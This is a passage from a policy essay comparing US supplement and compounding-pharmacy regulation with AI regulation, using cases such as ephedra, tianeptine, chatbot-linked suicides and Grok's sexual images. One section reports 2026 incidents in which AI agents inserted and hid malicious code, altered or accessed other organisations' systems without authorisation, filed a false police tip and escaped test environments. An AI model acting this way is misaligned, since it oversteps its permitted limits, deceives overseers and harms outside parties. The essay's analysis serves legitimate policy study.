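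The criminal case didn't establish that OxyElite Pro had damaged anyone's liver either. The guilty pleas were for misbranding. USPlabs' chief executive, Jacobo Geissler, and its president, Jonathan Doyle, admitted importing substances under false and misleading labels to avoid the authorities' attention. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals And Two Companies Sentenced In Scheme To Fraudulently Sell Popular* (2020) reports prison sentences of 60 months for Geissler and 24 months for Doyle. Prosecutors also alleged that the defendants had sold some products without finding out whether they were safe.

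In this case the seller broke existing law, and the regulator lacked information for the first five months. The law mostly worked, but only after dozens of people had fallen ill.

### Tianeptine

Doctors in some European, Asian and Latin American countries prescribe tianeptine for depression, but the FDA has never approved it. At high doses it acts like a weaker form of morphine. American shops have sold it in capsules and small bottles, often next to energy drinks, and it has become known as "gas station heroin".

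Michigan banned tianeptine in 2018, and that year the FDA sent warning letters to companies selling it as a supplement. The agency warned consumers in later years, and in January 2024 the seller of one brand, Neptune's Fix, recalled it after reports of seizures and other severe reactions. Partnership to End Addiction's *DEA targets tianeptine as Schedule I drug* notes that the drug kept growing more popular in products sold to improve mood.

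On July 8, 2026, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) proposed to ban tianeptine permanently by placing it in Schedule I, the strictest class of controlled drugs. Filter's *DEA Proposes Schedule I Ban for the First “Gas Station Drug,” Tianeptine* reports that the agency took public comments until August 7. The federal proposal came eight years after Michigan's ban.

Companies couldn't lawfully sell tianeptine in supplements, because the FDA doesn't consider it a dietary ingredient. The UConn School of Pharmacy describes it as falling "between the cracks" of regulation, which fits the enforcement better than the law. The FDA had to pursue sellers largely one at a time, and a small brand can disappear and return under another name.

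The authorities lacked a quick way to act against every seller at once. Schedule I status would give them one by making unauthorised sale or possession a federal crime. But it would also expose people to prosecution if they had become dependent on a product from an ordinary shop. Earlier action against the sellers might have avoided this.

### Supplements that contain hidden drugs

Some companies sell prescription drugs as supplements. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, analysed FDA warnings from 2007 to 2016 and counted 776 adulterated products, 757 of which contained drugs not listed on the label.

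| Marketed for | Products | Most common hidden ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual enhancement | 353 (45.5%) | Sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, or a close chemical relative |
| Weight loss | 317 (40.9%) | Sibutramine, which left the US market in 2010 because of heart risks |
| Muscle building | 92 (11.9%) | Steroids or similar substances |
| Other uses, mostly joint or muscle pain | 14 (1.8%) | Diclofenac, a prescription anti-inflammatory |

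One in five products contained more than one such drug. The danger is greatest for people who have good reason to avoid the hidden ingredient. A man taking nitrates for heart disease shouldn't take Viagra, because the combination can lower his blood pressure dangerously. He might choose a "natural" product for that reason and get the same drug without the warning.

Companies voluntarily recalled 360 of the 776 products, or 46.4 percent. For another 342, the FDA only published a notice. In 2015 and 2016, notices accounted for more than 80 percent of cases. The agency may have preferred notices because they are quick, but it also often had no company to ask for a recall. From 2012 to 2016, the FDA named no company in its warnings for 69 percent of the products.

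Warnings didn't always stop sales. The FDA found drugs in 28 products two or three times, at least six months apart, and 19 of them later contained a drug it hadn't found in them before. Two weight-loss supplements contained ephedrine six and eight years after the ephedra ban.

The count of 776 products doesn't show how common the problem is, because the FDA tests only some of what is on sale and focuses on suspicious products. Two large recalls also produced most of a spike in 2009. These sellers were breaking existing law, and the FDA often didn't know who they were. The lightly regulated category still helped them, because it is easy to hide an illegal capsule in a shop that routinely sells unapproved ones.

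| Case | First alarm | Outcome | Time between them | Main reason for harm or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephedra | September 1994, FDA bulletin | Ban took effect in April 2004 | 9 years 7 months | The FDA had to prove the risk with little evidence, some of which a seller withheld |
| OxyElite Pro with aegeline | September 2013, doctors in Hawaii | Recall in November 2013 | 2 months | The seller skipped a required notice, and nobody saw the pattern for five months |
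| Tianeptine | 2018, Michigan's ban | DEA proposed a federal ban in July 2026 | About 8 years | The FDA pursued illegal sellers largely one by one |
| Hidden drugs | Varies by product | Recalls of 46.4% of products found, 2007–2016 | Varies by product | Sellers concealed the contents and often their identity |

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The best-known AI cases don't divide as neatly into regulated and less regulated products. Three deaths involved three different kinds of chatbot.

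In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. Chai had made its model by further training GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The evidence is the widow's account and the messages that journalists saw, not a court's finding.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother sued Character Technologies that October, alleging that the chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. Character.AI was a companion app that ran on the company's own model, so it was neither a wrapper nor an altered copy. A judge let most of the case continue in May 2025, but courts assume at that stage that the allegations are true. The company agreed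 to settle in January 2026, so the suit ended without a finding on what caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August, his parents sued OpenAI, the frontier laboratory that makes ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Families filed seven more suits against OpenAI that November over other deaths and mental health crises.

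Chat logs show what a chatbot wrote, while investigators had no comparable record of what most ephedra users took. But investigators still can't tell from the logs whether the person would have died anyway. A doctor can sometimes test whether a drug is causing symptoms by stopping it and seeing whether they go away, but nobody can do this after a death.

These companies acted slowly or after lawsuits. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued.

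### A teddy bear built on another company's model

The clearest wrapper case involved no reported injury. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG published its tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In long conversations, the bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. This evidence comes from testing rather than from allegations in a lawsuit, but it doesn't show how often children heard such answers.

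OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models within days, and FoloToy took the bear off sale for a safety review before bringing it back later that month. As the model's supplier, OpenAI could cut off the product faster than any regulator could. A supplement ingredient supplier usually can't stop the sale of bottles already on the shelf. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had tested the toy.

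The shortage of wrapper cases does not mean that wrappers are safe. News coverage is biased towards well-known products, lawyers prefer to sue companies that can pay, and a family harmed by an obscure app may never find out whose model the app used.

### Sexual images and cyberattacks

Sexual-image apps let users turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which the city said had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The city said such sites depended on altered versions of open image models. In 2025 one operator agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. By then ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked access from California. The settlement doesn't prove the claims against the other operators, but the sites advertised their purpose openly.

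The largest known episode came from Grok, a chatbot made by the frontier laboratory xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both figures depend on what the group counted as sexualised. X restricted the feature in stages during January, after governments had opened investigations and two countries had blocked Grok.

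Cheap open models matter most clearly in cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

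The warning is an official finding about a trend, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from original open models, altered copies or closed models. Resold access may well mean access to a closed model that somebody else has paid for, in which case the attacker is using a regulated developer's product through an unauthorised seller.

Altered models also pose dangers that haven't yet led to documented injuries. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make a virus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but the test doesn't show that its instructions would work or that anyone has used them.

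| Harm | Type of product | What is established | What is alleged or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Belgium, 2023 | Altered open model (Chai) | He used the chatbot for weeks before he died | Whether it contributed to his death |
| Setzer's death, 2024 | Company's own model (Character.AI) | He used the service heavily | Whether it contributed; the case settled |
| Raine's death, 2025 | Laboratory's own chatbot (ChatGPT) | He discussed suicide with it | Whether it contributed; OpenAI denies responsibility |
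| Unsafe answers to children, 2025 | Wrapper (Kumma) | Testers received them | How many children did |
| Fake nudes on 16 websites | Altered open models, according to the city | One operator settled | The claims against the other operators |
| Fake sexual images on X, 2025–2026 | Laboratory's own chatbot (Grok) | It made them in large numbers | The total |
| Rise in cyberattacks, 2026 | Open models and resold access | The UK agency observed the rise | The share due to each type of model |

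The table offers weak support for the idea that harm concentrates on the less regulated side. Two of the most serious entries involve frontier laboratories' chatbots. But frontier rules barely address any of the harms in the table except the most destructive cyberattacks, so for most of these harms the laboratories' chatbots weren't really on a regulated side. It is like comparing a drug with a supplement when neither has been tested for the side effect in question.

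### Harm from medicines

Approved medicines cause far more emergency visits than supplements do. Nadine Shehab and colleagues, in *US Emergency Department Visits for Outpatient Adverse Drug Events, 2013–2014* (2016), found that medicines cause about four emergency visits for every 1,000 Americans each year, or roughly 1.3 million. They used the same kind of hospital surveillance that produced the estimate of 23,005 supplement visits a year. About 27 percent of the medicine visits led to a hospital stay, compared with about 9 percent of the supplement visits.

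Medicines therefore caused around 55 times as many visits, even though about half of Americans take a prescription drug in a given month and about half of adults take supplements. Doctors probably miss some supplement injuries, but even if they recognised only one in ten, medicines would still have caused more than five times as many visits.

Drug approval is meant to ensure that a drug's benefits are worth its risks. A count of injuries leaves out the benefits, so it doesn't show that approval fails. People who take medicines are also older and sicker on average, and many of the visits involve drugs that are risky because they are powerful, such as insulin and blood thinners. A blood thinner can cause a dangerous bleed in one patient and prevent strokes in many others. Ephedra's benefit was a few pounds of short-term weight loss, so even a small risk of stroke was hard to justify.

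Supplements account for a much larger share of cases in the liver injury data than in the emergency figures, though drugs still caused most of the injuries. *Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives in Herbal and Dietary Supplement Associated Hepatotoxicity* reports that supplements accounted for 15.5 percent of patients enrolled by a network of American hospitals in a study of liver damage from drugs and supplements. The share rose from 7 percent to 20 percent between 2004 and 2013. Specialist hospitals don't see a random sample of patients, however.

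### Closed models that misbehaved in 2026

Many of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026, including several that MacCarthy lists, involved frontier developers' closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents running on closed models from two leading American developers had followed instructions in unintended ways. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done.

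Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 went further, altering another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. The model could reach the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after it started selling access to the model. Besides the false police tip that Claude submitted, Anthropic has described four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

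Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. MacCarthy concludes that open and closed models can misbehave in the same ways and should face the same review. Meta, for example, intended to publish the weights of its next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them could have taken the model outside the federal review even if it behaved exactly like version 1.1.

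Some of MacCarthy's other arguments are less convincing. He points out that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example through further training. But the developer of a closed model can often see what customers are doing and cut off their access, which the publisher of an open model can't do. His evidence supports testing open models before release more strongly than it supports the idea that a test would protect people equally well afterwards.

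These incidents also don't show that closed models are more dangerous. Large laboratories run more tests and keep more records, while a similar incident on someone's laptop might never be discovered. The known harm from these incidents seems to have been small, while the suspected harm from consumer chatbots includes deaths.

### What can be said about rates?

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people used a product and how many it harmed. The ephedra reports lacked a good figure for either. The industry's estimate of 3 billion servings a year could mean about 2.7 million people taking three servings a day all year, or 12 million people doing so for 12 weeks, the longest use that Metabolife's label recommended. The same number of strokes would give a rate more than four times as high in the smaller group.

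Published case reports can't fill the gap. Zeijlon, Hantelius and colleagues (2021), in *Sports nutrition supplements and adverse events*, collected reports of 97 patients from medical journals. Almost half didn't say whether the patient took regular prescription drugs, and laboratories had analysed the suspected supplement in only four cases. The researchers point out that such a collection shows which injuries doctors report most, not which are most likely. Doctors tend to write about unusual cases, so a common injury may rarely appear.

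Large AI companies could do better because they can count their users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or around 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures distress among users, not harm caused by the chatbot, which may have made some of them safer and others less safe.

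So many people use ChatGPT that some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. If its 800 million users died by suicide at the worldwide average rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be around 72,000 deaths a year. A handful of lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number. Researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or study what happened when the company changed how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

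Small apps present the opposite problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that lawyers link eight deaths to a chatbot with 800 million users and one death to a companion app with 2 million. The app's rate looks 50 times as high. But with only one death, the app's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to almost six times as high, so the app might be no more dangerous than the large chatbot. For an altered model that people download and run at home, nobody knows the number of users or deaths.

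## Where does the comparison between supplements and AI break down?

Experience with supplement regulation is useful for AI only where the two kinds of product are alike in ways that affect safety. Cooper and colleagues examined the comparison for chatbots and similar tools that people use to look after their mental well-being. They presented their Cornell-led study in April 2026 at CHI, a leading academic conference on how people use computers.

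### Four kinds of well-being tool

The researchers first asked 18 experts in health technology, ethics and policy how to design such tools responsibly. Their answers had little in common, and some health policy experts didn't see why they were being asked. But comparing some tools to nutritional supplements and others to over-the-counter drugs made sense to all of them. The researchers then read more than 100 American laws, regulations, guidance documents and court cases, added two comparisons with services, and discussed the results with another group that included six new experts, for a total of 24.

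They sorted the tools by what each one guarantees, and by whether its maker is more like the seller of a product or the provider of a service:

- **Supplement:** The tool promises to make generally healthy people feel better but guarantees nothing.
- **Over-the-counter drug:** Clinical trials support the tool, and it guarantees relief for people with a specific condition.
- **Yoga instructor:** The tool guides people through an activity, such as keeping a journal. Good or bad guidance can change the benefit, but the maker guarantees none.
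- **Primary care provider:** The tool guarantees effective treatment or, failing that, a referral to someone who can provide it.

The experts then said which risks mattered most for each kind of tool. They gave supplement-like and yoga-like tools the same ratings, so the two share a column here.

| Risk | Supplement or yoga instructor | Over-the-counter drug | Primary care provider |
|---|---|---|---|
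| Harm to the user's safety | Relevant | Top priority | Top priority |
| The tool doesn't work | Less relevant | Top priority | Top priority |
| People use it in place of clinical care | Top priority | Relevant | Less relevant |
| People use it in place of friends and other self-care | Top priority | Relevant | Relevant |
| It gives the public a rosy picture of mental illness | Top priority | Less relevant | Less relevant |
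| Unequal access | Relevant | Top priority | Top priority |
| Distressing comments | Important | Less relevant | Less relevant |

The guarantee, rather than the distinction between products and services, explains nearly all the differences in the table. The experts worried more about what people give up to use a supplement-like chatbot than about whether it works. For example, someone with severe depression might talk to the chatbot and never see a psychiatrist.

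Their relaxed view of safety is harder to accept. They broadly agreed that supplements have little benefit and little risk, but ephedra was dangerous despite having little benefit.

Most participants from medicine, health policy and health technology thought benefits for many users can justify severe harm to a few. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Other participants, mainly from ethics and design, had strong reservations. The drug comparison is weak because a lamotrigine patient has a diagnosis, a prescriber and good evidence of benefit. At the same rate, serious harm would affect about 800,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

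The experts also disagreed about whether a supplement-like tool can be a responsible design. One saw nothing wrong with a useless tool unless it harmed somebody. Others thought that a tool's being of little use was enough to disqualify it, or that problems were inevitable when makers judged their tools mostly by user feedback. One suggested warnings strong enough to deter people, like those on tobacco, but doubted they would work, since people eat Oreos despite the nutrition label.

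The study reports expert opinion, and the researchers deliberately interviewed no users. It also leaves open how to treat a chatbot that moves between categories, such as one that discusses dinner and then self-harm. It doesn't address the dangers that frontier rules cover either. Its four categories describe what a tool does for its user, so they don't cover the danger of a model that helps its user break into a hospital's computers.

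### A supplier can cut off a wrapper

The developer of a closed model can monitor the requests that a product built on it sends and can cut off that product's access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear. A supplier of herbal extract has no such control over the supplements made with it. OpenAI says in NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that its rules apply to every developer using its models and that it monitors and enforces them.

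AFP reported that FoloToy's bear was soon running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Before the end of the month, Futurism found that customers could choose two of OpenAI's newest models for the bear, so the suspension had apparently ended.

Suppliers also seem to check little before giving developers access. Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes how US PIRG, the group that had tested the bear, signed up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that the group found more than 20 toys running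 on ChatGPT.

This difference weakens the supplement lesson for wrappers on closed models. But the supplier has a reason to be lenient, since it earns money from the wrapper, and may have a reason to be too strict if it also competes with the wrapper. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of what AI regulators could learn from drug regulation, notes that small AI companies depend on a few large cloud providers, which depend little on them. A wrapper that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no model supplier that can cut it off.

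### Nobody can recall a downloaded model

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

A supplement recall misses some bottles, but those eventually run out. If it removes 99 percent of the remaining capsules, it prevents about 99 percent of the remaining harm. Recalling a downloadable AI model would be less effective because the model can be copied. If 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99 percent of them delete it, the other 100 still have perfect copies, and any one of them can supply everyone else.

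The ephedra ban came late, but it took the herb out of ordinary shops. Regulators have almost no power to remove a published AI model, so the case against relying on action after release is much stronger for these models than for supplements.

Taking a model down from the main hosting sites won't stop a determined attacker, but it can still reduce its use. Casual users may not bother to look for it elsewhere, and established companies will probably stop offering it. Most people also move on to newer models.

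Some customers value the permanence of published models, and most of these models are probably harmless enough that nobody would want to recall them. But unlike a decision to wait, a decision to publish can't be reversed. Tests before release help only with dangers that the testers can foresee, and they would have to foresee what other people might later train the model to do.

### Harm to people who never used the product

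Someone who takes a weight-loss capsule mostly risks their own health, though young children are sometimes harmed when they find a parent's supplements. With AI, the injured person is often not the user. "Nudify" apps harm the people whose photographs are altered, and an attacker who uses AI to break into a company can harm its customers.

The AI Now Institute makes a similar point about ordinary commercial AI. Employers, police forces and banks often use it on people who have less power than they do. Those people may not know it is being used, and may lack the information or authority to challenge a bad result.

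Much of the supplement record is irrelevant when AI harms someone other than the user. It doesn't matter whether a buyer understands the disclaimer if somebody else bears the risk. Injury reporting also differs, because an attacker whose malicious code works has no reason to report it. The victim might report the attack, but probably won't know which model the attacker used.

This difference also removes one of the best arguments for light regulation, which is that adults should be free to decide what they swallow. US law already restricts some medicines because of what buyers might do with them. Since 2006, pharmacies have had to keep cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check buyers' identification and limit how much each person can buy, because people can turn the drug into methamphetamine. The remedies are safe enough for someone with a cold, so a trial in patients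 with colds would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, testing whether a chatbot gives its users good advice wouldn't reveal how useful it is to criminals.

### Software changes after sale

Many AI products change while people are using them, whereas the capsules in a bottle stay the same after purchase, though the next batch may differ. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Hundreds of millions of people could have received the faulty version without choosing it, but those who did also got the fix without having to return anything.

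A supplement recall depends on customers hearing about it, whereas a company that runs an app or model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. The supplement lesson about slow removal therefore applies less strongly to these products.

The lesson about misplaced trust is stronger for AI, because a test result can go out of date. Suppose a companion app passes a careful safety test in January, and in March the model's developer replaces the version the app used with a new one. The app's maker has changed nothing, but the app's certificate now describes a product that no longer exists. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers describe planned changes in advance. Once the agency has authorised the plan, they can make those changes without a new review. But an app's maker can't easily describe changes that the model's developer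 will decide on.

A downloaded model stays the same until somebody changes it. That makes old test results more reliable, but the copy also keeps any faults the developer has since fixed.

### Derivatives keep the original's abilities

Most supplements don't come from drugs, and red yeast rice is unusual because it can contain the same compound as a drug. But a model derived from an open-weight model starts with nearly everything the original learned, and removing its refusals leaves its knowledge of chemistry or hacking mostly intact.

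The supplement lesson about substitutes is stronger for AI, because a derivative model can be about as capable as the original without its safeguards. Even a little switching to a much more dangerous product can do a lot of damage.

However, the lesson about a market too large to inspect is weaker for AI. Officials can't learn about fish oil by testing kava, so they would have to test supplements more or less one by one. A tester who removes an open-weight model's safeguards and then measures what it can do learns something about thousands of possible derivatives, which is one argument for placing duties on the original developer. Somebody could still add new abilities with specialised data, so the result isn't an upper limit. The test also doesn't show how a particular derivative behaves with its users.

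### Compounding pharmacies and the 2012 outbreak

Compounding pharmacies are a closer parallel to altered AI models than supplement makers are. These pharmacies prepare medicines to order, for example by turning a tablet into a liquid for a child or leaving out a dye that a patient is allergic to. The pharmacist often starts with an active ingredient that the FDA has approved in another company's product, but the agency doesn't review the altered version for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale.

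In September 2012 doctors in Tennessee linked a case of fungal meningitis to a steroid injection near the spine. The steroid, from the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts, contained mould. By the CDC's final count, 753 people in 20 states fell ill and 64 of them died. The company was licensed as a pharmacy to fill individual patients' prescriptions, but it was manufacturing drugs in bulk under an exemption written for pharmacies. It had shipped more than 17,000 vials from the suspect batches to clinics in 23 states.

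The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006, but the agency's authority over compounders was uncertain. This was partly because the Supreme Court had struck down limits on advertising compounded drugs on free-speech grounds in 2002, and lower courts then disagreed about whether the rest of the compounding law survived. Congress settled the question with the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013, which removed the advertising limits, confirmed the older rules for traditional pharmacies (section 503A) and created a category for larger operations (section 503B).

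| | Traditional pharmacy (503A) | Outsourcing facility (503B) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Patients with individual prescriptions | Can also supply hospitals and clinics without prescriptions for named patients |
| FDA approval of each product | Not needed | Not needed |
| Drug manufacturing rules | Exempt | Apply, with FDA inspections |
| Copies of approved drugs | Not "regularly or in inordinate amounts", with an exception for a documented patient need | Generally only during a shortage |

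The law ties duties partly to scale, so a company that wants to operate like a manufacturer has to accept some of a manufacturer's rules. But registering as an outsourcing facility is voluntary, so a pharmacy can grow and stay in the more lightly regulated category as long as it can show a prescription for each patient.

### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Demand for the weight-loss drugs semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold as Zepbound) exceeded supply from 2022. Orrick's *FDA Moves to Shut the Door on Large-Scale Compounding of GLP-1 Drugs* (2026) explains that outsourcing facilities can use bulk ingredients to compound drugs if the finished drug is on the FDA's shortage list. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Moves to Permanently Close the Door on Compounded GLP-1s* (2026) puts the price of compounded copies at about $150 to $300 a month, compared with more than $1,000 for the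 brand-name drugs.

The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and gave compounders a few months to stop making copies. According to FDLI's *The FDA Is Right to Prohibit Mass Production of Unapproved GLP-1 Drugs* (2026), compounders sued and lost, then asked the agency to add the drugs to a list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities can use whether or not there is a shortage. In April 2026, the agency proposed to refuse because it found no clinical need (FDA, 2026).

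Traditional pharmacies had another way to continue, because they can copy an approved drug if a prescriber documents that a change makes a significant difference for a particular patient. Some therefore added a vitamin. FDA (2026) responded that semaglutide with vitamin B12 may still be "essentially a copy", though the agency doesn't intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer such prescriptions a month. In September it sent a warning letter to Empower Pharmacy in Houston. *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026) reports that inspectors had found the same justification repeated across large numbers of prescriptions, and that the agency thought the pharmacy's huge output suggested the claimed differences were a pretext. The agency also objected to telehealth sites whose ready-made menu options steered doctors towards a predetermined choice.

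The trade in compounded weight-loss drugs continued anyway. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) describes Diane Kinkade, a 72-year-old whose doctor wouldn't prescribe one of these drugs because he thought the side effects outweighed the benefits. A telehealth site gave her a prescription after a brief questionnaire. She paid $250 a month for compounded tirzepatide, when the manufacturer would have charged $399. She switched partly to save money and partly because her doctor had refused her the regulated product, much like a user who turns to an altered model after a closed one refuses a request.

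The harm from compounded semaglutide is unclear. *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports involving compounded semaglutide* (Buntz, 2026) counts reports that have the same weaknesses as reports about supplements, and the approved versions cause side effects too. Supporters of compounding argue that it widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need versions made for them, according to *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Parduhn, 2026). People make much the same case for open-weight models.

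The government is also widening one exemption while trying to narrow another. In October the health department said it would let small compounding pharmacies make six peptides that the FDA hasn't approved (Lupkin, 2026, *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*).

An exemption for customised work can turn into an exemption for mass copying. *Safety risks in the GLP-1 market* (2026), from the Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against unsafe medicines, reports that some "small" pharmacies now produce as much as drug manufacturers. An AI rule that exempts modified models because their makers are usually small could have the same result if one modified model gains millions of users.

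US compounding law and the EU's guidelines on modified AI models treat trivial changes in opposite ways. A pharmacy that changes a drug too little to matter has made a copy, which is illegal to sell in large amounts. The EU guidelines generally exempt a developer from a model provider's duties if its change uses little computing power, however many people use the result.

The comparison with compounding pharmacies fits a company that fine-tunes a model and sells it under its own brand, but it fits an anonymous uploader poorly. Regulators can revoke a pharmacy's licence and inspect its premises, and a prescriber stands between the pharmacy and the patient. Pharmacies also usually try to preserve a drug's intended effect, and mould contamination is accidental, whereas someone who trains the refusals out of a model is deliberately removing a safeguard.

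### Should AI regulators copy the FDA?

The AI Now Institute put this question to a group that included former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. Many answered "No, at least not in that exact form", though the group didn't try to reach a consensus.

The AI Now Institute argues that drug-style approval suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models inside them. A regulator can check whether a hiring tool picks good candidates fairly, because the tool has a definite purpose. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model or test it for every possible harm, and its maker might not claim any specific benefit to test. The institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation for these models, since financial regulators deal with risks that spread through a whole system. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models, including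 the training data, so that others can evaluate the applications built on them.

This is nearly the reverse of current American frontier rules. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering an approval system for frontier models themselves, after several preparatory steps. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because different tests suit models and apps. A regulator doesn't need a complete list of harms to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break into a power company, so testing for a few named catastrophes makes sense for the model. A test of whether a chatbot handles a depressed teenager well makes more sense for the finished app.

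The study also found that the FDA's power is greatest before a drug goes on sale, when the company needs the agency's permission, and drops sharply afterwards. A second benefit of approval is that companies have to produce evidence they would otherwise have no reason to collect. Before the FDA required research, people knew much less about how drugs worked. DSHEA largely gave up that benefit for supplements, and frontier rules call for evidence about catastrophic risks but hardly any about whether a product helps its users.

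The FDA is itself a flawed example for an AI regulator to follow. By one 2022 estimate, 65 percent of its funding comes from fees paid by the companies it regulates, and it has to report to those companies on how it spends the money. An AI regulator might also have to test models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which would create another conflict of interest because those companies sell AI themselves.

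Drug regulation also relies on doctors, who can decline to prescribe a drug they distrust, and on insurers, who can decline to pay for it. Few people play a similar role for AI. In this respect AI is more like supplements than drugs, since anyone can buy a supplement without a prescription and insurers rarely cover them.

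## Which remedies worked for supplements, and would they work for AI?

The two main safeguards Congress has added to supplement law since 1994 are injury reporting, in 2006, and recall powers, in 2011. Both help only after a product is on sale. Other remedies are proposals, voluntary schemes or foreign laws, so a few have long track records and others have none.

### The physicians' ten proposals

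The American College of Physicians, a professional body with 163,000 members, published the broadest current plan in July 2026. *The American College of Physicians Proposes Modernizing DSHEA Framework* (McEvoy, 2026) lists the plan's ten recommendations, most of which have a rough equivalent for AI.

| The physicians' proposal | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| FDA review and approval of every supplement, including those already on sale | A licence for every app and altered model |
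| More money for the FDA | More staff for the offices that receive frontier developers' reports |
| Stronger recall powers and injury reporting | Power to withdraw a model or app, and reports of harm to individuals |
| More money for the FTC to police marketing | The same, for AI adverts |
| A public database with an identifier for each product | A public register of apps and models |
| Standard international terms | Standard names for models and their versions |
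| Good manufacturing practice and full ingredient labels | Disclosure of the original model and any changes to it |
| Supplement data in electronic health records | A place in the record for a patient's use of chatbots |
| Better conversations between patients and clinicians | Clinicians who ask about chatbots |
| Continued funding for federal supplement research | Public research on how AI products affect their users |

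In *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health* (2026), the American College of Physicians accepts that some supplements, mainly vitamins and minerals, have good evidence for them. It objects to the many that lack it, and to hidden ingredients, wrong doses and interactions with prescription drugs. According to Food Safety Magazine's *U.S. Physicians Urge Regulatory Reform of FDA Dietary Supplement Oversight* (2026), the college cites 79,071 adverse event reports between 2004 and 2021. These reports can't show how often supplements cause harm, so ephedra and the hidden drugs are better evidence for the college's case.

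Two trade associations rejected the main proposal. The Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN) replied that hidden drugs and disease claims are already illegal, so they show a need for enforcement, not a failure of DSHEA. Nutrition Insight's *NPA and CRN reject ACP call for US supplement regulatory overhaul* reports that CRN also argued that approval would divert the FDA from the most dangerous sellers. CRN does support more money for the agency, injury reporting and a product register. The Natural Products Association (2026) conceded much less, calling the industry "more than adequately regulated" and warning that approval would raise prices and keep new ingredients off the market.

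CRN's argument fits the hidden drugs but not ephedra, which companies could lawfully sell until the FDA had proved its case. Enforcement has also been limited. *Breaking the gridlock* (Kapoor and Sharfstein, 2015) reports about 400 FDA inspections for more than 15,000 manufacturers. If those are yearly inspections of different firms, each firm can expect one about every 37 years. The agency found significant deficiencies in about two-thirds of its inspections. More money would help, but the FDA would still need to know which products are on sale.

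### Product listing

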